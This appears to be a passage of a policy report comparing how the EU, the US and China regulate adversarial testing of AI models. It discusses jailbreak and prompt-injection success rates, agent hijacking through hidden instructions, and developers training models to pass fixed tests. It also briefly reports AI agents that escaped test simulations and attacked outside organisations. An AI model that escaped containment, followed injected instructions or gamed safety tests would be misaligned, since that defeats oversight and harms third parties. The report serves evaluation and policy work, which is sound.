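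The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, mainly ones that weren't already in informal contact with the office. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

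The first dispute about the limits of these powers concerns the agents that attacked outside organisations during tests in the summer. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Euronews report, both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

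Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but when a model escapes from a simulation, its developers didn't intend to test it in those conditions. The code is broader, because its signatories also agree to assess and reduce risks during development. If the lawyers are right, the most dangerous stage of adversarial testing, when developers have switched the safeguards off, could be largely exempt from binding law.

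The office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, compared with about 100 employees at UK AISI. Outside experts and ENISA can supplement this staff. Even a small team could test several companies' models with the same attacks, budget and judge, which the Act doesn't require companies to do.

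### Vague duties and fixed numbers

The table compares the rules with the seven items that a complete test specifies. The right-hand column combines Article 55 with the code.

| Item | High-risk systems, Article 15 | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Kinds of attack, but not the attacker's skill or access | At least as skilled as the likely misusers in the developer's own scenarios |
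| System version | The whole system, throughout its lifecycle | The most advanced and widely used versions, and those with few or no safeguards |
| Attack goals | None | Four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Attack budget | None | "Adequate" time and computing power, with 20 working days as a guide |
| Judge | None | Developer's choice, described in its report |
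| Metric | Declared to buyers for accuracy only | Developer's choice, described in its report |
| Pass mark | "Appropriate" | Developer's own criteria, with a safety margin |

Supporters of open wording can argue that numerical targets for resisting attacks go out of date quickly. A law written in 2024 might have required agents to resist 90% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro would now do with no defence. Nolte and colleagues, who want more detailed standards, concede that such standards struggle to keep up with technology. The code's drafters avoided this problem by requiring state-of-the-art techniques. Three months after they finished, the retest of 12 defences showed how little fixed lists of attacks reveal. Without any amendment to the code, a developer that still relies on such a list can now hardly claim to use state-of-the-art techniques.

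But open wording is harder to enforce. To penalise a company for inadequate safeguards, the AI Office would have to show that the company's own criteria were unreasonable or that the company misapplied them. A company with low standards and thorough paperwork would be difficult to challenge. Other developers couldn't tell in advance what would be enough to comply, and cautious ones might spend far more on testing than their competitors.

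The EU uses numbers where it wants certainty. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that figure as technology develops. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". For a serious cybersecurity breach, the code sets a limit of five days from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. EU rules for banks also require red-team tests at set intervals. A number is easier to keep current in a document that the Commission can amend than in the Act itself.

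The risk of outdated rules is a good reason not to write a particular attack or a permanent pass mark into law. But readers need the number of attempts per goal, the judge's error rates and the result without safeguards whichever attack the testers use, so that risk doesn't justify omitting them. The code could require developers to report all three without telling any company how to build or defend its model. Until it does, a developer can choose the attack budget that makes its safeguards look strongest, and the AI Office has to ask each company separately for the details needed to detect this.

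## The United States: from the 2023 red-teaming order to the 2026 voluntary tests

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Act, and no general federal law requires developers to test their models against attackers. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which they can issue quickly but a successor can revoke in a day. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report red-teaming results to the government. President Trump repealed it in 2025, and in June 2026 he ordered voluntary tests of how well models can hack. Those tests measure a dangerous capability, not whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. The closest the government has come to measuring robustness is a testing centre's comparisons of American and Chinese models.

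### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods and often in collaboration with the developer. The definition did not specify who the attacker is, how long the attacker may try, or who decides whether an attack has worked.

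The duty to report applied to "dual-use foundation models", which were large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its safeguards prevented users from accessing those abilities. Until the Commerce Department set more precise conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

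Developers had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the standards agency NIST, and describe what they had done to improve those results. Until the guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

The interim rule required companies to report red-teaming results but not to red-team, though IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the duty as a requirement to red-team. A company that had never tested its model for self-replication had nothing to report on it, and no result, however bad, would have kept a model off the market. The reports could still have given the government comparable figures from several companies, but only if NIST had told them all to test in the same way.

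NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. In July 2024 it published a draft on managing the misuse of such models, followed by a second draft in January 2025. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting but didn't complete it. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

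### What NIST's documents specify

NIST's guidance was independent of the order and remained in place after the order ended. The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises organisations to evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are, but lets them choose the metrics and decide how much risk to tolerate.

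A companion document on generative AI, which the 2023 order had requested, is more specific about attacks. According to IAPP, it advises companies to red-team for prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and the generation of malicious code. Neither document specifies how many attempts to make or what result is good enough.

AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks, defines the terms for describing a threat model. Two laboratories that use it will mean the same thing by "white-box" or "data poisoning", but they could still run quite different tests because it doesn't set out a test procedure.

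AI 800-2, which NIST issued as a draft in January 2026, comes closest to a protocol. It gives advice on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. Better practice in these areas would prevent many of the faults that Chouldechova and colleagues found in chatbot tests. But a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks doesn't test a model against an attacker who adapts, however well it is run. A developer could follow the draft carefully and still report a near-zero attack success rate for a defence like the 12 that Nasr and colleagues retested.

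### DeepSeek against American models

NIST's testing centre, CAISI, has published several comparisons of American and Chinese models. The best known, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

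To test resistance to attack, CAISI combined openly harmful requests with a well-known jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

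These figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing and the judge is accurate enough on both groups. Judge error alone is very unlikely to explain the jailbreak gap. If both groups had really complied half the time, the judge would have had to miss at least 84% of the American models' harmful answers to report 8%, and flag at least 88% of DeepSeek's harmless answers to report 94%.

Differences in set-up are a more serious possibility. People use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services, where separate filters can block an answer that the model would have given. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. The 8% may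 therefore come from products with filters and the 94% from a model without them. Comparing R1-0528 with gpt-oss alone would have removed most of this difference, because gpt-oss is also downloadable, but NIST's announcement gives no separate figure for gpt-oss.

The announcement also omits the number of attempts per request and the judge's error rates. The hijacking ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%, and a company deciding whether to use DeepSeek for an email assistant would treat the two cases very differently.

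CAISI also had a political assignment. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and in the announcement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The gap of 86 percentage points is still good evidence that R1-0528, as CAISI ran it, was much easier to jailbreak with a known technique. It is weaker evidence about how well DeepSeek trains its models to refuse, or how easily attackers could jailbreak them with new techniques.

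### A better test in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes its methods in more detail and includes adaptive attacks. GLM-5.2 is a downloadable Chinese model. The table shows the tests of the model's resistance to attack and its safeguards.

| Test | Attacks | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking an agent with known attacks | Best of 31 public attacks for each model | 4 attacker tasks, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | Never hijacked |
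| Hijacking an agent with adaptive attacks | Automated search tailored to each model, run 5 times | 1 attacker task, 1 hiding place | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, fewer than closed American ones |
| Malicious hacking requests | None, then the best of 30 public jailbreaks | 30 requests | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Sensitive biology questions | None, then public jailbreaks | Number not given | Answered more often than American models |
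| Developing software exploits as an agent | None | 10 tasks | Never refused |

GLM-5.2 scored perfectly against known attacks but not against an attacker who adapted. CAISI had warned in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that fixed tests have this weakness. However, the adaptive test covers only one task and one place to hide the attack, so its ranking of models might change with other tasks.

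For the known hijacking attacks, CAISI used one set of cases to choose the most effective attack on each model and another to measure its success rate. Using the same cases for both can inflate the result. Suppose 30 attacks each succeed on 10% of cases, independently. If a tester tries them all on the same 30 cases, the highest measured success rate will be about 22% by chance, more than double the true rate. For the jailbreaks, the assessment doesn't say whether CAISI used separate requests to choose the best one.

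With only 30 hacking requests in the set, even a model that refused all of them could have a true compliance rate of almost 10%. Language models graded the answers, and CAISI gives no error rates for their grading. CAISI measured both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail each answer contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so counting compliant answers alone would have overstated how useful they were to an attacker.

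The two hacking results also show how much a model's results depend on which requests testers choose. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a stated malicious purpose but helped with every exploit task, none of which included such a purpose. Security professionals also develop exploits, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse those tasks.

The DeepSeek figures are hard to interpret because CAISI tested the American and Chinese models in different set-ups, as it discloses. In the security and safeguard tests, it left the American models' filters on, as they are for the public, and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on their own servers, but it doesn't show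 whether American developers train more robust models.

Other recent comparisons tested only capability. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, contains no robustness results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared another Chinese model's hacking ability with that of American models with their filters switched off. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, and the best American models completed 28.5. Switching the filters off is sensible in a capability test, but the results don't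 measure how well those filters resist an attacker.

### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

The first was to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This limited release may come before a public one. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according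 to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order doesn't use the word "red-teaming" or mention jailbreaks. Two models that were equally good at hacking would get the same designation, even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none. The government could use its 30 days to attack a model's safeguards, but the order doesn't direct it to.

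That omission matters because safeguards determine who can use the ability the benchmark measures. A high score on the NSA's benchmark would show that a model like GPT-5.6 is worth safeguarding, but it took resistance tests by UK AISI to discover that the safeguards could fail within hours.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Weeks earlier, AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. The administration hasn't published the text, but it discussed the contents with company executives. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. People familiar with the framework expected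 it to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. They also said that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

American open-weight models are exempt. The administration wants to avoid slowing innovation, and open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for open models, which nobody can patch or recall afterward.

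### Voluntary tests or a licence?

The order, by its own terms, does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has created a licensing system anyway. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare.

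His argument rests on what happened in the weeks after the order:

- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. The models returned on 1 July.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only. It said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news".
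- On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. Conner concludes that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary "in name only". Industry executives similarly told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

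The administration disputes this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, but also that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A better argument against calling this a licensing system is that, as Lawfare reported in June, the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, the action against Anthropic looks more like a single intervention, or a continuation of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, than a general rule.

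A licensing system normally has a power to stop a product and a standard that the product must meet. The events of June and July are good evidence of such a power. A standard may also exist, but the public and companies outside the talks can't see it, so developers bear some of the burden of a licence with little of the predictability it would normally bring.

### The seven-page framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework's text in August and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text and the legal authority behind it. On 30 October, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information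 on AI Testing Framework*.

The government had to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by another law, and internal deliberations. Seven pages would leave little room for a detailed test procedure, though the separate classified benchmark may contain one.

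Keeping the test tasks secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models on published tasks and a detailed hacking benchmark might help criminals. But those reasons don't explain why developers shouldn't know which models are covered or what follows from a high score. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether the government will review their model.

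The testing centre's independence is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders would more easily trust a centre close to the White House if they could check its methods, as they partly can for GLM-5.2.

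### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise those assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets an attack budget or a pass mark. Like the 2023 federal order, both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they did, but the public can read some of these disclosures.

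Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, gives companies an incentive to red-team. A company has a defence against enforcement if it discovers a violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming, corrects it, and otherwise follows NIST's risk framework or an equivalent. IAPP described the provision as a way to comply by showing that one had red-teamed, but testing alone wouldn't be enough. The provision is attractive because it removes a reason not to look for failures. It also gives NIST's voluntary framework some legal force, although the framework doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and kept debating whether to replace it, so the defence is more useful as a model for other states than as a protection companies can count on.

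State laws also face federal opposition. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a single national policy and directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, argues that Congress should override state laws only if it first creates a strong federal system, and then only on the matters that system covers, such as tests for catastrophic risk.

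Several bills would make testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. It comes closest to a mandatory robustness test, because the programme would include attacks by skilled red teams. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would also require evaluation before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination, which testers can measure without an attacker. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add security testing and independent audits for frontier systems. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed compulsory testing as something for Congress to consider.

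### Should testing stay voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it is faster. The administration went from an order to a finished framework in two months, while the European standards bodies missed their deadline by more than a year. Voluntary tests are also easier to change when attackers find new methods, and a developer who wants help may show the testers more than the law could compel, as OpenAI may have done with UK AISI. The NSA knows things about hacking that no company or university does. Trump also argues in his order that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation.

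The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways a voluntary scheme can leave gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short. The exemption for open models suggests that the criteria already cover too few. Whether the review is too short is harder to judge. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 working days that the EU's code suggests for an evaluation, but evaluators can do little in that time without enough access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it, and little time. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major models before and after release, but they didn't cover every leading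 company or require anyone to publish the results.

The case for flexibility is strongest for the hacking benchmark, where the government has expertise it can't share and the threat changes quickly. It is much weaker for safeguards, because a hospital or bank that buys an AI system needs to know how the system behaves under attack, and it can't learn that from a secret capability score. The present arrangement also leaves companies with the uncertainty that opponents of regulation worry about. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in the industry were longing for a return to Biden-style regulation, under which the reporting requirements had at least been public.

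## China: fixed pass rates for generative AI services

China sets fixed pass rates for generative AI services, which the EU and the United States do not. Under its current standard, at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These pass rates make a result easy to check, but the company writes the questions itself, many of them concern political content, and none has to be a jailbreak. In one outside test, a DeepSeek model would just have met the 90% mark on plain questions. When researchers added jailbreaks, it gave unsafe answers at least 95% of the time in many categories.

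### From test to registration

The legal duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, links this document to the security assessment in Article 17 of the measures.

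Its successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so the legal force comes from the Interim Measures. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, which their own services have to meet.

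A service goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company builds banks of test questions, tests its model and writes a report. It can hire an outside assessor or do the work itself. Under TC260-003, an in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments.

2. The company files through the CAC's local office.

3. Officials may run their own test. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, in passages reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, that a CAC team had audited a company's model in its conference room. The company failed the first time and passed on its second try after some "guessing and adjusting".

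4. The CAC adds the service to a public list. Products built on it have to display the model's name and filing number.

A product that only calls a filed model through its API registers with the local office instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 products had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

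Under TC260-003, a company that missed a threshold did not automatically fail the assessment. It could record that it "does not conform", explain why and describe its plan to improve, and the overall conclusion would be that it partially met the requirements. The 2025 standard is stricter as written, because a model complies on output safety only if it achieves every expected result. Neither document specifies what the CAC must do about a service that does not meet the requirements.

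### Questions, samples and pass marks

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups, with a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Questions per risk | Questions in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values", e.g. subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, e.g. disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
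| Violating other people's rights, e.g. privacy or health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, e.g. medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, but the bank needs at least 2,000 questions, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870. It also builds one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. It then draws random samples from all three banks.

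| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | same bank | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The pass marks have not changed since 2024. TC260-003 required two software-judged samples, one using keywords and one using a trained classifier. The 2025 standard merges them into one and also requires the banks to cover every language and type of output that the service supports. Its main text contains only the 90% mark, while the refusal marks and the sizes of banks and samples are in an annex of reference methods.

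News reports often confuse these figures. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* describes a 2,000-question exam, but 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank, and a test sample can be as small as 1,000. Companies may prepare far more questions than the minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them political. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes the Journal's passage.

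The bank of questions that a model should answer is the best-designed part of the test, because it catches a model that does well on the other samples by refusing everything. It has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, which are subjects an over-cautious Chinese model would avoid. However, the test counts only whether the model answers, so a model can pass this part by reciting the official line.

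The weakest part is the judging, because the company writes its own rules for recognising each risk and neither document requires it to measure how often its judges are wrong. Suppose 12% of a model's answers are unacceptable, and the judge catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reported failure rate is 0.70 × 12% + 0.01 × 88%, or about 9.3%, which is low enough for the model to pass.

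### A service that fails 85 of 1,000 questions

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions and people find a listed risk in 85 of the answers. The other 915 answers, or 91.5%, are acceptable. The pass mark is 90%, so the service passes this part of the test and would still pass with 15 more failures.

The 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptable answers runs from 89.6% to 93.1%. The company has met the rule, but the service's true rate could still be just below 90%. If the regulator required the whole interval to be above 90%, a service could fail no more than 81 questions, and this one would be rejected.

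The interval applies to all the questions of this kind that the company could have written. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the interval for the bank is narrower, from 7.3% to 9.7%. The company can then be fairly confident that its model would pass on the full bank, but less confident that it would pass on questions written by anyone else.

A company is more likely to pass by luck if it can repeat the test with new samples. A model with a true failure rate of 11% has about a 17% chance of passing on one sample of 1,000, and about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five independent samples. Neither document limits how often a company can draw a new sample or requires it to report the ones it discarded.

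### What a pass leaves out

Because the pass rate is a single average, a model could fail every question on commercial violations, which may make up as little as 5% of the question bank, and still pass comfortably. TC260-003 told companies to pay close attention to AI that could deceive people, replicate itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage.

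The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, so filtering that output does not help a model pass. This makes the result more useful to someone who downloads the model and less useful to someone who uses the finished product. The two can behave very differently. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) describes American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers and found that much of the censorship disappeared.

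The 2025 standard requires companies to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks and to check their models regularly for backdoors. An assessor verifies this by reading the company's documents and logs, without running any attacks. TC260-003 required companies to take measures, such as suspending service, against anyone who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. This limit would hinder an attacker who learns from failed attempts. The 2025 standard lets each company choose how many such entries trigger the measures.

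### Chinese models under jailbreaks

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, ran a close approximation of the official test with an attacker added. They wrote 100 questions for each of TC260-003's 31 risks and tested seven Chinese models with them, leaving out the results for the two risks that need expert judgement. They then rewrote 1,000 questions from ten categories using three known kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers to plain questions across the four groups. The DeepSeek figures are for tests in Chinese.

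| Model | Plain questions, unsafe | With jailbreaks, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 95% to 100% in many categories |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | typically 80% to 90% |
| QwQ-32B | 26.6% | over 85% in nine categories |
| Hunyuan | 3.9% | 1.9% on average |

The official test would have approved DeepSeek-V3, even though the model was unusually easy to jailbreak. V3 would have narrowly passed the 90% mark, but it failed almost completely against known attacks. Tencent's Hunyuan resisted those attacks. ByteDance's Doubao would have missed the mark, with about 19% of its answers unsafe, but the four-model group that includes Doubao and Hunyuan averaged about 67 points better than V3 under jailbreaks.

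V3's pass also depends on the mix of questions. If its maker had spent all 870 free questions on the "core values" group, where V3 did best, its expected failure rate would have been about 7%. If it had spent them on discrimination, where V3 did worst, the rate would have been about 11%, and V3 would probably have failed. (Both figures count the two risks that Ying and colleagues left out as passes.)

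Ying and colleagues don't state whether they tested the model versions used in filed services. People checked all of DeepSeek's answers to jailbreaks but only samples of the other models' answers, so part of the gap could come from the judging. The jailbreaks were a fixed set, so Hunyuan's 1.9% doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

Other tests of DeepSeek had similar results. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), from the state-owned operator China Unicom, cites an American test in which every harmful prompt succeeded against R1. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* describes getting instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max in English. The trick that worked on Qwen had been used against ChatGPT three years earlier.

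English seems to be a particular weakness. V3 averaged 12.9% on plain questions in English, which would fail the standard, and R1 averaged 62.2%. The 2025 requirement to test every supported language should expose such gaps. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Woo that Chinese chatbots can be easier than American ones to jailbreak in English. Researchers outside China also told Woo that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography. Both can be true because the official test covers ordinary requests for such material but not jailbreaks.

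### Newer Chinese guidance

Chinese officials and their advisers have begun to consider risks beyond content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a leading standards body published in September 2025. In January 2026, TC260 circulated a draft guide to using AI securely, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026).

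On 18 May 2026, the national computer emergency response team announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity testing* classifies it as a testing requirement still under deliberation. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) schedules a standard on the basic security of AI agents, which will be mandatory, unlike GB/T 45654. It would be the natural place for prompt injection tests, which a bank of questions typed by a user can't replace.

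### Training to the test

Critics of pass marks usually object that developers will train their systems to reach the mark without making them safer. China's 2025 standard makes this easy because it suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require a different bank for the final assessment. Telecom Live, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that prepare chatbots for the official test.

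Some of this training is desirable. If practice on 2,000 questions teaches a model to handle similar questions that it hasn't seen, the rule has worked. It becomes a problem when the model learns only the questions on the list. Defenders of pass marks have three remedies, and China uses each to some extent.

Random sampling stops a company from picking the questions its model handles best. It doesn't help if the model has trained on the whole question bank, because every sample then consists of questions from its training data.

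Refreshing the bank helps if enough of it changes. Both documents call for updates at least once a month, but they don't specify how many questions must be new. Suppose a model has learned to pass every old question but fails 40% of new ones. If a tenth of the bank is new, the overall failure rate is 4%. More than a quarter of the bank would have to be new before the model was likely to fail the test. A regulator could learn more from the same questions by reporting the failure rates for old and new ones separately, since a large difference would show that the model had learned the old ones.

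Hidden questions are the strongest remedy, and the CAC's own tests seem to use them. But the company that passed by "guessing and adjusting" had little idea what to fix, and outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are fair. The questions also don't stay hidden for long, because a company can log whatever officials type into its model. If officials drew 1,000 questions at random from a secret bank of 50,000 for each test, one company would see 2% of the bank. An agency that collected the logs of 50 clients would have about 64% of it, so a hidden bank needs refreshing too.

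## Biometric spoofing tests and red-team tests of banks

Under Android's rules, a fingerprint reader or face scanner must withstand fakes before a phone maker can use it, and the largest banks in the EU must let hired hackers attack their live systems. The biometric test produces a number that must stay below a limit, while the banks receive no score but must test properly under an authority's supervision and fix the weaknesses the testers find. Lawmakers could copy either approach for AI, although both rely on conditions that general-purpose models don't meet.

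### An error rate for each kind of fake

Testers call it a presentation attack when someone tries to unlock a phone with a photograph, video or mask of its owner. Phone makers used to report mainly how often a sensor accepts a random stranger and how often it rejects the owner. Android Developers Blog (2018) pointed out that neither rate measures how well the sensor resists an active attacker. A face scanner could accept only one stranger in 50,000 and still unlock for any printed photograph of the owner.

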